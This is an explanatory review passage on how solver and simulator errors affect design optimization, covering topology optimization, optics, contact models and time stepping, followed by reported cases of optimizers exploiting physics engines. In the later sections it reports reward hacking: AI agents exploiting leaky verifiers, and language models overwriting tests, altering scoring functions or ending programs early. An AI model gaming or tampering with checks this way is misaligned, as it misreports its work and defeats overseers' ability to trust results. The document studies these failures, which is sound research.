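This is consistent with the convergence estimate, which applies to one fixed design on ever finer meshes. In topology optimization the design usually changes with the mesh, so however fine the mesh, there can be a new design for which the solver's error is large. Convergence for each individual design therefore doesn't give a uniform error bound across all designs.

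### Point hinges and high contrast

Convergence under mesh refinement can be extremely slow even for a fixed design. Topology optimization programs usually fill empty elements with a very weak material so that the equations keep a unique solution. If the filler in a heat-flow problem conducts a thousandth as well as the metal, the exact conductivity of a fine checkerboard is the geometric mean of the two, or 0.032 times the metal's. A simulation with one four-node element per square gives 0.5 times the metal's.

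Dividing each square into smaller elements reduces this error, but at a rate that depends on s. Pimanov and Oseledets point out that s can become arbitrarily small as the filler gets weaker, and that the worst case is a point hinge, where two solid elements meet only at a corner. For a hinge between square cells, solving the equation near the corner gives

s = (4/π) arctan √γ,

where γ is the filler's conductivity divided by the metal's. If the two are equal, s is 1. If γ is a thousandth, s is about 0.04, and halving the elements removes only about 5 per cent of the squared error. To halve the squared error at that rate, the elements would have to be more than 5,000 times smaller.

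A stronger guarantee holds for designs without such hinges. Pimanov and Oseledets use a condition called quasi-monotonicity, which requires the conductivity to have only one peak on a small circle around any node. In a design made only of metal and filler, only point hinges violate it. If the condition holds, s is at least 1/4 for every design and every filler, so halving the element size cuts the estimate of the squared error by at least 29 per cent. The factor |u|² still differs between designs and grows with the number of corners.

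The guaranteed bounds described earlier hold for all these designs, including those with hinges, but they can be too large to be useful. To keep the error small for every design the optimizer can reach, the engineer has to restrict the designs as well as choose a good solver.

### Filters, finer elements and a penalty on error

The most common restriction is a filter. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (Papadopoulos, 2023) describes a density filter, which replaces the density at each point with a weighted average over its neighbourhood before the solver runs. The filter turns a checkerboard much finer than the neighbourhood into an even grey, which is weak under the cube rule, so the optimizer gains nothing from the checkerboard.

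Papadopoulos proved that if the exact filtered problem has an isolated optimum, some sequence of discretized optima converges to it as the mesh is refined, and no checkerboard persists in that sequence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will find this sequence, because the problem can have many local optima.

A second approach is to change the elements. In a honeycomb mesh, neighbouring elements always share a whole edge, so solid elements can't meet only at a corner. *HoneyTop90* used hexagonal elements without a filter and produced no checkerboards. Rahmatalla and Swan kept the square elements but made the density vary continuously across their boundaries. This also prevented checkerboards, but on a coarse mesh of 60 by 10 elements their beam contained layers and islands of material, which faded as the mesh became finer. Rahmatalla and Swan also note reports of mild checkerboards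 with eight- and nine-node elements, which fits the remaining false stiffness of about 0.17.

The same fault can occur inside a single element. *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization* (Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar, 2018) discusses methods that place many density values within each large element, which can make optimization about 3 times faster in two dimensions and 30 times faster in three. If the densities vary too finely for the element's displacements to follow, the simulation treats pieces of material separated by gaps as though they were joined. Filtering suppresses these patterns but also removes fine detail, while more elaborate elements quickly increase the computation required. The paper therefore uses error indicators to refine only the elements that need it.

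A third approach, proposed in *Robust regularization of topology optimization problems with aposteriori error estimators* (Ovchinnikov, Zorin and Oseledets, 2017), is to add an error estimate to the computed compliance, so that the optimizer minimizes an upper bound on the true value. If the bound is genuine, solver error can't make a design look better than it is. The regret is then at most the amount by which the bound overstates the compliance of the truly best design. The optimizer may still pass over a good design if its error estimate is large.

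Pimanov and Oseledets developed this idea using an estimator E based mainly on jumps in the computed heat flow between neighbouring elements, since the true flow has no such jumps. They minimized Φ_h + C E, where C is an adjustable weight. The gradient of E requires one more adjoint solve, which nearly doubles the computation.

Their test problem was to distribute a limited amount of conducting material over an evenly heated square plate. They represented every design on a 64-by-64-cell grid, optimized it by one of six methods, then recalculated its compliance on finer meshes up to 512 by 512. Lower compliance is better, and the table gives it in units of 0.00001.

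| Optimization method | Compliance on 64 × 64 mesh | Compliance on 512 × 512 mesh | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node elements, no correction | 4.57 | 5.25 | 15% |
| Four-node elements half the size | 4.46 | 4.80 | 8% |
| Nine-node elements | 4.72 | 5.03 | 7% |
| Small filter | 5.04 | 5.49 | 9% |
| Large filter | 6.24 | 6.45 | 3% |
| Error penalty | 4.63 | 4.76 | 3% |

On the coarse mesh, the uncorrected checkerboard design looked slightly better than the one optimized with the error penalty. On the fine mesh it was 10 per cent worse, and its computed compliance would probably rise further with refinement. The large filter made the prediction more accurate but excluded so many designs that the result was the worst of the six. Halving the element size produced a design that performed nearly as well on the fine mesh as the one optimized with the penalty, although its estimated remaining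 error was about ten times larger.

These numbers may make the penalty method look better supported by theory than it is. Φ_h + C E is a proven upper bound only if the design is quasi-monotonic and C is large enough. In the experiments, designs became quasi-monotonic once C exceeded about 0.6, but Pimanov and Oseledets have no proof that this must happen and call it surprising. They chose C = 1.2, the value used for the table, after seeing results for many values. The comparison also covers only one two-dimensional problem.

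### Near a resonance

Optical designers solve Maxwell's equations, which are also linear. For light of a single frequency ω, the electric field E satisfies

−ω²εE + ∇ × (μ⁻¹ ∇ × E) = J,

where J describes the source, and ε and μ are the permittivity and permeability of the materials. Because of the minus sign, however, the quantity that corresponds to a(v, v) can be negative. The right-angle argument behind Céa's lemma therefore fails, and so does the compliance identity. The solver's error can make a device look better or worse than it is.

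Chaumont-Frelet and Ern (2023), in *Asymptotic optimality of the edge finite element approximation*, prove a weaker substitute for Céa's lemma,

(1 − γ) ‖E − E_h‖ ≤ the smallest error possible on the mesh,

where γ is now a number that shrinks to zero as the mesh gets finer. On a coarse mesh γ can exceed 1, and the inequality then gives no information.

How fine the mesh must be depends on the design. Every resonator has frequencies at which a small source produces a very large field. Chaumont-Frelet and Ern's stability constant, which measures how strongly the field can respond, grows in inverse proportion to the distance from ω to the nearest such frequency. A mesh adequate for one device may be much too coarse for a similar device closer to resonance.

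Error estimators have the same weakness. *Frequency-explicit a posteriori error estimates for finite element discretizations of Maxwell's equations* (Chaumont-Frelet and Vega, 2020) shows that the constants relating a standard estimator to the true error can become very large on coarse meshes at high frequencies or near a resonance. The estimator may then seriously understate the error, which is a particular problem if the program uses it to decide when the mesh is fine enough. The constants stop depending on the frequency once the mesh is sufficiently fine, but the required fineness can be hard to calculate.

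For waves in one dimension, a solver using 20 of the simplest elements per wavelength computes resonant frequencies about 0.4 per cent too high. That error would hardly matter for a device with a broad response, but it is four times the width of a resonance that is 0.1 per cent wide. Reducing it to a tenth of that width would take about 130 of these elements per wavelength, although more elaborate elements need far fewer.

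The sensitivity would remain even with a perfect solver. Suppose a resonator for infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres has a resonance 0.155 nanometres wide at half its height. Maxwell's equation contains ω² and ε only as a product, so if the real permittivity is 0.1 per cent higher than the simulated value everywhere the field reaches, the resonant frequency is lower by a factor of √1.001, or about 0.05 per cent. This moves the resonance by 0.775 nanometres, five times its own width. For a standard resonance curve, the response d widths from the peak is 1/(1 + 4d²) of the maximum, which here is 1/101, so the device delivers about 1 per cent of the predicted response at its intended wavelength.

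A temperature change of about ten degrees Celsius alters silicon's permittivity by roughly this amount. In a measured photonic device, an edge a few nanometres out of place also shifts the resonance. An optimizer set to maximize the field at one exact wavelength will tend to move towards designs with narrow resonances, because these can have the highest peaks, but they are also the hardest to predict.

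### Positive energy, not linearity

The strong guarantees available for heat flow and elasticity come from a positive energy that the exact solution minimizes. Linearity alone isn't enough, since Maxwell's equations are linear but lack these guarantees. Some nonlinear problems also have such an energy, and Chouly and colleagues cite recent work that extends the two-sided bounds to convex minimization problems in general, including nonsmooth ones. The protection that designers are said to get from linear physics therefore comes partly from this energy instead.

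Because the field equations are linear, the solver solves only one system of equations for a fixed design and frequency, with no earlier time steps from which errors could grow. Away from resonance, this system has exactly one solution.

These proofs don't establish that the equations describe the object. Small-strain elasticity leaves out buckling as well as permanent bending, so an error bound can correctly show that the computed displacement of a thin bracket arm is close to the equations' exact solution even though the real arm would buckle.

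## Why contact, friction and time stepping resist such guarantees

Rigid-body simulators use a few laws to describe what contact does, which is to keep bodies apart and slow them when they slide. They don't calculate how atoms repel one another or how rough surfaces interlock. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that this would take far too much computation for a robot.

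### The laws of rigid contact

Take one point on a robot's foot, at height d above the floor. Let N be the force with which the floor pushes up on it. The foot can't sink into the floor, the floor can't pull, and the floor pushes only if the gap is closed. In symbols,

d ≥ 0, N ≥ 0 and d N = 0.

This is the Signorini condition. Friction adds a sideways force F, which by Coulomb's law can't exceed μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. The permitted combinations of N and F form a cone around the vertical that widens as μ grows. If the foot stays still, friction takes whatever value inside the cone keeps it there. If the foot slides, friction equals μN in magnitude and points directly against the motion.

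These laws don't give the force as a function of the motion. If a 10-newton block rests on a floor with μ = 0.5, friction could be anything from 0 to 5 newtons in any direction, depending on the other forces on the block.

### From the laws to a complementarity problem

A ball of mass m has vertical velocity v. Over a time step h, gravity and the floor change it to

v⁺ = v − gh + Nh/m.

The gap must not be negative at the end of the step. The simulator requires d/h + v⁺ ≥ 0 and N ≥ 0, with at least one of the two quantities equal to zero. Mathematicians call this a complementarity condition.

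Suppose the ball weighs 1 kilogram and rests on the floor, and the step is 2 milliseconds. If N were 0, the ball would end the step moving down at 0.02 metres per second, which the first inequality forbids. So v⁺ must be zero, and N is 9.8 newtons. If the ball starts 1 millimetre above the floor, d/h is 0.5 metres per second and N = 0 is correct.

With several contacts, a force at one changes the velocities at the others, so the solver must determine jointly which contacts separate, stick or slide. Four feet, each with these three possible states, allow 81 combinations, not counting the directions of sliding.

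Contact without friction is tractable. The forces solve a convex minimization problem and the motion is unique, as Beker and colleagues recount in their history of the subject. Frictionless contact therefore keeps the kind of energy principle that protects the heat-flow solver. Friction removes this principle because the limit on each friction force depends on a normal force that the solver is still calculating. The full problem isn't convex, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

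### No solution, or two

John Jellett found in 1872 that Coulomb friction can leave a rigid body's motion undetermined, and Paul Painlevé reported in 1895 that the equations of motion may have no solution. Both problems can occur with a sliding rod.

Push a uniform rod across a floor like a pencil, tip first, with its upper end trailing behind. Friction pulls back on the tip, which turns the rod and drives the tip downwards. If θ is the rod's angle to the floor, l half its length and Ω its rate of rotation, the vertical acceleration of the tip is

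a = [1 + 3 cos θ (cos θ − μ sin θ)] N/m + l Ω² sin θ − g.

The square bracket is usually positive, so a larger support force pushes the tip up harder. But if tan θ = 2 (an angle of about 63 degrees) and μ = 1.5, the bracket equals −0.2, and the support force accelerates the tip downwards.

If the rod isn't rotating, the tip falls into the floor when N = 0. Holding the tip level would require N = −49 newtons for a 1-kilogram rod, but the floor can't pull, so no permitted force keeps the tip from falling through. If the rod rotates fast enough for l Ω² sin θ to exceed g, the tip can either lift off with N = 0 or stay on the floor with a positive N, and the laws don't determine which happens.

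For a uniform rod, this requires μ above 4/3. *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016) calls that unrealistic for a pencil on anything but the coarsest sandpaper. The threshold is lower if more of the mass is near the middle. For a rod with 30 per cent of the uniform rod's moment of inertia, the same calculation gives 0.66, which rubber on dry concrete can reach.

Simulators that advance in time steps avoid some of these failures, because a large force can stop the tip within a single step. Beker and colleagues cite a proof that a solution exists if some motion would open every contact at once, each at a speed greater than the friction coefficient times its sliding speed. A box on a table meets this condition, but a body wedged between opposing surfaces doesn't. Suppose a box overlaps the walls on both sides by 1 millimetre. With steps of 2 milliseconds, the box must move right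 at 0.5 metres per second or more to clear one wall, and left at least as fast to clear the other in the same step.

The time step doesn't restore uniqueness, because the forces may not be unique even if the motion is. A 40-newton box can rest on its four corners with 10 newtons at each, or with 20 newtons at two opposite corners and none at the others. The solver's starting guess, or the order in which it visits the contacts, can then determine which forces it computes. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, found that some common solvers left the corners of a motionless cube pushing against one another, as if stretching it. If a robot's score includes the forces on its feet, it may depend partly on these arbitrary details of the solver.

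The error bounds for heat flow limit how far the computed solution can be from the one exact solution. Problems with friction may have no exact solution, or several.

### Small changes that alter the contacts

A foot swinging forward at 1 metre per second towards the edge of a stair passes over if it's a tenth of a millimetre above the edge, but stops if it's a tenth of a millimetre below. This is true of real feet as well as simulated ones, so even a very accurate simulator can predict the wrong outcome. A small bound on the error in position therefore doesn't give a small bound on the error in the score.

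Finding where bodies touch is a separate source of error in a simulator. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight contact-detection methods, none of which gave correct contact points in every test. Engines also often simplify shapes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot-hand research, describes how a single convex hull fills an object's hollows with invisible material. If an engine represents a mug this way, a fingertip can't enter the handle.

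Errors can then grow from step to step. If a simulation gets the tilt of an upright metre-long rod wrong by 0.01 degrees, the error grows to about 11 degrees in two seconds. A controller that senses and corrects the tilt can stop this growth, so a long simulation can still be useful. But feedback can't help if the controller relies on a force that the real floor doesn't supply.

Beker and colleagues cite a result showing that, for systems with abrupt forces such as Coulomb friction, differentiating the time-stepped simulation can give a wrong gradient whose error doesn't vanish as the steps shrink. The simulated motion may therefore be accurate while its gradient sends the optimizer in the wrong direction.

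### How engines relax the laws

Most engines replace the exact laws with easier ones. Each of these contact relaxations leaves a characteristic error.

One common relaxation replaces the round friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid. The simplest version limits friction separately along two horizontal axes. Suppose a block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 slides at 1 metre per second, 10 degrees away from one axis. Real friction would slow it along a straight line, and it would stop 18 millimetres to the side of the axis. With the pyramid, friction at first points 45 degrees from the axis and is 41 per cent too strong. It quickly removes the sideways motion, so the block stops only 3 millimetres to the side. Adding faces brings the pyramid closer to the cone but takes more computation.

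Another relaxation keeps the round cone and drops a term from the exact law, which makes the problem convex. At a sliding contact, the relaxed law requires

v⁺ + d/h = μs,

where s is the sliding speed and v⁺ the speed of separation. A body sliding at constant height has v⁺ = 0, so it hovers at

d = hμs.

With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a sliding speed of 1 metre per second, the simulated floor supports the body across a gap of 1.6 millimetres. The gap disappears when the contact sticks.

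The formula implies that smaller steps remove the hovering, and Le Lidec and colleagues found errors proportional to the step. But Abuelsamen quotes a paper on the solver in the robotics simulator Drake that reports that the effect remains as the step shrinks. Softened contacts may explain the difference. If an engine corrects gaps over a fixed time instead of one step, that time replaces the step h in the formula.

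Softening contact is another relaxation, which lets bodies overlap slightly in proportion to the load and guarantees a unique solution. But it also makes static friction behave like drag in a thick liquid, which resists only while something is moving. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slips down however hard the fingers press. *Lodos* reports this fault in most robotics simulators.

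For a single contact, the slipping speed is easy to estimate. Le Lidec and colleagues report that MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robot learning, makes the softness a small fraction α of the contact's response to force, which here is 1/m. If the engine damps sliding at a rate b, friction balances the weight when

s = αg/b.

With illustrative values of α = 0.01 and b = 100 per second, the object slips by 1 millimetre per second, or 6 centimetres in a minute. Neither the object's mass nor the grip force appears in the formula. Real materials deform slightly under load, but Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo's softness is there to help the solver and doesn't represent any material. They consider Drake's choice more physical.

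### Solvers that stop too early

Even a good contact law gives wrong forces if the solver stops before it converges. Many engines use projected Gauss–Seidel, which updates one contact at a time as if the other forces were already correct, then repeats the pass over all the contacts.

Put a cube of mass M on a cube of mass m, and treat each surface as one contact. The solver first sets the floor's force to support the lower cube plus the current estimate of the load above. It then updates the force between the cubes. Working through the two equations shows that each sweep multiplies the remaining error by

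M/(M + m).

The error halves in about seven sweeps if the upper cube is ten times heavier than the lower one, but takes almost 700,000 sweeps to halve if it's a million times heavier. In the second case, a solver that starts from zero force would reach only 1 per cent of the force needed after 10,000 sweeps, so the upper cube would fall almost freely into the lower one. When Le Lidec and colleagues tested this mass ratio, the contact-by-contact solvers reached their iteration limit without converging. Starting from the previous step's forces helps when contacts persist.

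Abuelsamen argues that a grasp combines most of these difficulties. A hand makes many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, with an object much lighter than itself. Walking is usually more forgiving, because the robot makes a few contacts with ground that doesn't move.

The table combines the classifications of Beker and colleagues, Le Lidec and colleagues and Abuelsamen. It's approximate, because every engine adds its own modifications.

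| Engine | Change to the contact laws | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX | Pyramid instead of friction cone | Friction favours certain directions |
| Chrono | Convex relaxation | Sliding bodies hover |
| MuJoCo, Drake | Convex relaxation with soft contacts | Hovering, slipping and overlap |
| RaiSim | Friction need not directly oppose sliding | Sliding removes too little energy |
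| Siconos, Dojo, Simple, Kamino | None | Solver may fail to converge |

Beker and colleagues call the soft convex versions the default for reinforcement learning, where robustness and speed matter most, but recommend the exact laws for grasping. A program's name may not indicate which laws it uses. Abuelsamen points out, for example, that an experiment reported as using Isaac Lab may run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo, and the two produce different errors.

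### Time steps that create energy

Numerical integration can go wrong without any contact. A weight on a spring has position x and velocity v, and oscillates at ω radians per second. Per unit of mass, its energy is

E = ½(v² + ω²x²).

The simplest integration method, explicit Euler, uses the old position and velocity to calculate both new ones:

x⁺ = x + hv

v⁺ = v − hω²x.

Substituting these into the energy gives

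E⁺ = (1 + ω²h²) E,

because the terms containing xv cancel. If ω is 10 radians per second and h is 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step. After one second it's 2.7 times too large, and after ten seconds about 21,000 times. Steps a tenth as long reduce the error to about 10 per cent per second but don't remove it.

The implicit Euler method uses the new position and velocity on the right-hand side, and divides the energy by the same factor at every step. The method is stable, but it loses 63 per cent of the energy in the first second. An optimizer can exploit that error too, since a gait that would shake a real robot may look steady in the simulator.

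According to Beker and colleagues, most engines use symplectic Euler, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. For the spring, this conserves the quantity

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

exactly. With the same ω and h, the energy therefore moves up and down by about 5 per cent but never drifts. This holds only if hω is below 2. A 1-kilogram foot on a floor with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre oscillates at 1,000 radians per second, so steps longer than 2 milliseconds make the simulation blow up.

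Contact weakens these results because they assume a force that varies smoothly. Methods that are more accurate for smooth motion can lose that advantage if a foot lands in the middle of a time step.

Correcting an overlap can also add energy. If a foot has sunk 2 millimetres into the floor, removing the overlap in one 2-millisecond step requires an upward speed of 1 metre per second. A free body leaving the floor at that speed would rise 5 centimetres. Many engines therefore remove only part of the overlap at each step. Removing a fifth would cut the speed to 0.2 metres per second and the rise to 2 millimetres, but the bodies would overlap for longer. A search that rewards jumping could find solutions that create overlaps to gain height.

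### What the available guarantees cover

Some relaxed problems do have strong guarantees. In the convex relaxation, the solver starts with the velocities that the bodies would have without contact forces, then finds the closest permitted velocities, using a distance weighted by mass. The permitted velocities form a convex set, so if the set isn't empty, it has exactly one closest point. The heat-flow solver similarly finds the closest temperature profile on its mesh.

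The same geometry limits the energy. If no bodies overlap at the start of a step, standing still is one of the permitted motions. Moving to the closest point of a convex set that contains zero can't increase the distance from zero, so the contact forces can't add kinetic energy during that step, a property engineers call passivity. Passivity fails if bodies already overlap, because standing still is no longer permitted, and that is how the sunken foot gains energy.

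Soft contacts give a unique solution in every case, and the pyramid version always has at least one solution. These properties matter because a robot may need billions of simulated steps to learn a task, and a crash wastes the run. But they don't limit how far the relaxed motion can be from the motion under the exact laws. The hovering block's motion, for example, is unique, and its contact forces add no energy.

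Engineers can check a bracket by refining the mesh and calculating upper and lower bounds on its compliance. Contact simulators have no general equivalent of this check. More iterations only bring the forces closer to a solution of the relaxed laws, so a softly held pen still slips in simulation. Beker and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly solves relaxed problems and corrects them. If it converges, the result satisfies the exact laws, but nobody has proved that it always converges.

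The exact laws are also idealizations. They treat bodies as perfectly rigid and usually describe the friction between two surfaces with a single coefficient. A real rod in Painlevé's configuration bends slightly, so it still moves in a definite way, but that motion depends on stiffnesses that the rigid-body equations leave out.

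## Reported cases of optimizers exploiting physics engines

Researchers have known since the early 1990s that optimizers exploit errors in physics simulators, but for a long time most examples circulated by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases.

### Free energy from time steps and collisions

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, presented virtual creatures built from jointed blocks. He bred populations of about 300 for 50 to 100 generations, keeping the best fifth each time. When he rewarded swimming speed, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at that stage used a simple Euler method, whose errors build up when motion is fast. For the weight on a spring described earlier, oscillating ten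 times faster would raise the false energy gain per step from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the time step.

Sims also rewarded jumping. Some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and flung them into the air. After he fixed these faults, evolution produced creatures that moved in physically possible ways.

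Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots to travel across the ground. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. As a result, evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the floor within a single step. The engine pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

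In the video game NERO, players placed walls around evolving robots to teach them to steer around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. A little-known bug in the game's engine, Torque, made this possible, and the developers had to close the loophole.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning also find such faults. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders earned a point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists exploits by both teams from OpenAI's post on the project. Hiders pushed ramps through walls, and seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

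### Physics that the simulator left out

In box surfing, the best-known behaviour from hide-and-seek, a seeker climbed onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the agents' movement command applied a force to them whether or not they were touching the ground. A real person standing on a box has nothing outside it to push against. The exploit needed no numerical error, because the simulated world allowed such a force.

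Baker and colleagues tracked the agents' strategies by recording how far objects moved and how many the agents locked in place. Surfing appeared after 380 million games. The researchers left it in, and the hiders countered it by locking every box before the seekers could move. They did, however, penalize agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square, to stop hiders from fleeing the play area while shielding themselves with a box.

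A missing rule also explains the floating solar panels in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. The objective was to maximize the energy an arrangement of panels would collect in Boston on one June day. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program that generated the arrangement, and an optics simulator scored each version. One early search produced a floating design about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Light would pass beneath real panels in those positions, but no rule required anything to hold them up.

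A coding agent inspected the results, found the problem and wrote a new check to fix it. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground, follows shared corners to the others and penalizes any design with panels it can't reach. A panel attached at a single corner would still pass, so passing the check doesn't mean that a structure would stand.

Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists working with him supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, an arrangement nobody had needed the model to handle before, and the model wrongly gave it a very low energy.

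### Errors in arithmetic and geometry

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The objective was to stop the plane quickly without straining the aircraft or the pilot. The search almost immediately returned nearly perfect controllers, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The controllers were applying so much force that the value became too large for the program to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain.

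The solar search produced a geometric version of this fault after the coding agent had dealt with the floating panels. For each small patch of panel, the simulator traced a ray towards the sun and tested whether another panel blocked it. The new designs contained slivers and stacked panels less than a millimetre apart. At that distance the test missed the blocking panel, so the simulator could count the same sunlight on several panels. The light collected is proportional to the sun's brightness, so the simulator is linear in the sense used for the bracket, but the test for a blocked ray is not linear because it gives a yes or a no, like the test for whether a foot is touching the floor.

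A rigid-body engine can also report a contact that doesn't exist. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated cases in which a robot placed a can correctly in a basket and the can then shot out. PhysX 5.3.1's distance calculation treated any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as too thin to use. The small pieces of a thin basket wall fell below that limit, and the engine reported overlaps of about 2 centimetres between objects that were well apart. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap within one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

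A later version of PhysX uses a far smaller threshold. With that change, one robot policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts instead of 89, and no objects shot out. In a separate test with the original threshold, extra solver iterations roughly doubled the speed at which cans left the basket.

### Checks that an AI agent can satisfy or disable

The numerical checks applied to programs and mathematical constructions written by AI agents can have similar gaps. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose programs and an evolutionary search to keep the best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a "leaky verifier", which tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points.

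Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at every tenth. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them. The checkerboard in topology optimization is a similar case, in which the solver enforces balance only for the deformations its mesh can represent. A finer grid would catch this function, but a similar function can pass on any fixed grid. Only a check that also covers the points between samples, such as one that uses a proven limit on how fast the function can change, can rule out all such functions.

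Some agents tamper with the test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cases in which language models trained by reinforcement learning overwrote the tests for their code, altered the scoring functions or ended the program early. Denying the agent access to the scoring files would prevent this, but a more accurate solver wouldn't. Tampering doesn't require a language model. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program-repair system that scored candidates by comparing their output with target outputs stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received full marks.

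### Repairs that led to another exploit

The physicists in the carbon project patched their model so that atoms could no longer coincide. The next search found another very low energy by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The solar search also exploited one fault after another. Its final designs showed much more modest gains, with the new design collecting 2.9 per cent more energy than the best earlier one, an open cube with the same panel area.

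Optimizers can exploit flawed objectives in the same way. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and first scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, which rewarded tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Tall creatures kicked a foot upwards while falling on their heads, and some scored almost ten times as well as before. Gravity worked correctly throughout, so these were not exploits of the simulator.

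Repairing faults one at a time can't show that none remain, because each search returns only the highest-scoring design it finds. In the earlier example of a simulator that overrates 100 designs in a million, correcting only the winner would leave 99 overrated. Repairs work better when they remove a whole class of errors, as a better integration method does.

### What the collections can't show

These reports can't show how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the searches without them. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They had asked for submissions on digital evolution mailing lists, which reach few people who design optical chips or aircraft parts. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 more anecdotes from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Neither collection is representative enough for comparing kinds of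 physics.

Entertaining failures also spread more widely. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, offers a video of "bloopers" in which his creatures cheat. Structural engineers who find a checkerboard pattern switch on a filter, and few would think the pattern worth an anecdote. Retelling can also drop qualifications. In Packt Hub's list, the hiders learned to flee with a box only "in rare cases", but Dharna and colleagues describe the same behaviour without mentioning that it was rare.

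Obvious errors are also more likely to be reported. A robot walking up a wall is clearly wrong, but a walking controller that is 5 per cent slower on hardware than in simulation would attract no attention. Many of the engines were built for speed or animation, not for predicting hardware, so their faults may be weak evidence about a slower contact simulator that engineers have checked against measurements.

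Optimizers can also exploit tests on physical hardware. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit to produce a steady oscillation. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the test lasted only 2 milliseconds. An oscilloscope showed that the frequency wasn't steady.

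### Physics, search method, freedom or objective

Most reported exploits come from contact simulators. Researchers usually pair contact simulators and field solvers with different optimizers, kinds of design and objectives, and any of these differences might explain the pattern. Some cases don't follow the usual pairings.

| Case | Physics | Search | What it could change | Solver exploit reported? |
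|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | Contact or water | Evolution | Body and controller | Yes |
| Lipson and Pollack's crawlers | Slow motion, solved by minimizing energy | Evolution | Body and controller | No, and they built robots |
| Hide-and-seek | Contact | Reinforcement learning | Controller only | Yes |
| Checkerboards | Linear elasticity | Gradients | Material in every element | Yes |
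| Solar panels | Linear optics | Language model | Almost any set of triangles | Yes |
| Gagné's lenses | Linear optics | Evolution | Lens dimensions | No, but one lens was 20 metres thick |
| Magnesium stent | Nonlinear deformation | Language model | About 1,650 preset values | No |

The search method can't fully explain which simulators get exploited. Gradient methods exploit elasticity solvers, and a language model exploited an optics simulator within a few hundred candidates. Evolution produced Sims's impossible swimmers, but it also produced crawlers that Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack turned into real robots. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, an early survey of such work, records that their simulator computed slow motion by minimizing energy, the kind of principle that protects the heat-flow solver. The comparison is imperfect because crawling slowly is also easier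 to simulate.

Freedom in the design matters more than the number of variables. The solar search could place triangles almost anywhere. In the stent project, someone first had to describe the part by a fixed set of dimensions, so every candidate was recognizably a stent. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* reports that the improvement held up in an independent, more detailed model of the whole deployment, even though the physics was nonlinear. But that search used only fifteen simulations, so it had few chances to find an error in the simulator. In hide-and-seek, the bodies were fixed, but the agents still found exploits because the controller was free.

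The objective determines whether exploiting an error raises the score. When a contact engine pushes overlapping bodies apart, it gives them speed, which helped Cheney's vibrating robots because their score depended on travel. The same kind of correction usually ruins an attempt to put a can in a basket. Some objectives also have a physical limit, and any score above it must be wrong. *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of design tasks for AI agents, uses a conservation law that limits how intense a neutron beam can be. Similarly, a solar structure can't absorb more sunlight than enters its space. Walking speed has no equally simple limit, although a simulator could check whether a robot gains more energy than its motors supply.

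The argument that the physics itself is at fault depends on how common errors are before anyone optimizes. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a program that checks every time step and flags objects moving faster than gravity or the robot could move them. In 260 attempts at five tasks with thin-walled containers, it flagged 59, including 40 of the 44 failures. In the other 45 tasks, it flagged only 12 of 146 failures. The robot's policy was fixed during these tests, so it was not being optimized to exploit errors. The same fault also occurred in the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. By comparison, when Pimanov and Oseledets recalculated their six optimized heat-flow designs on a finer mesh, the compliance rose by 3 to 15 per cent.

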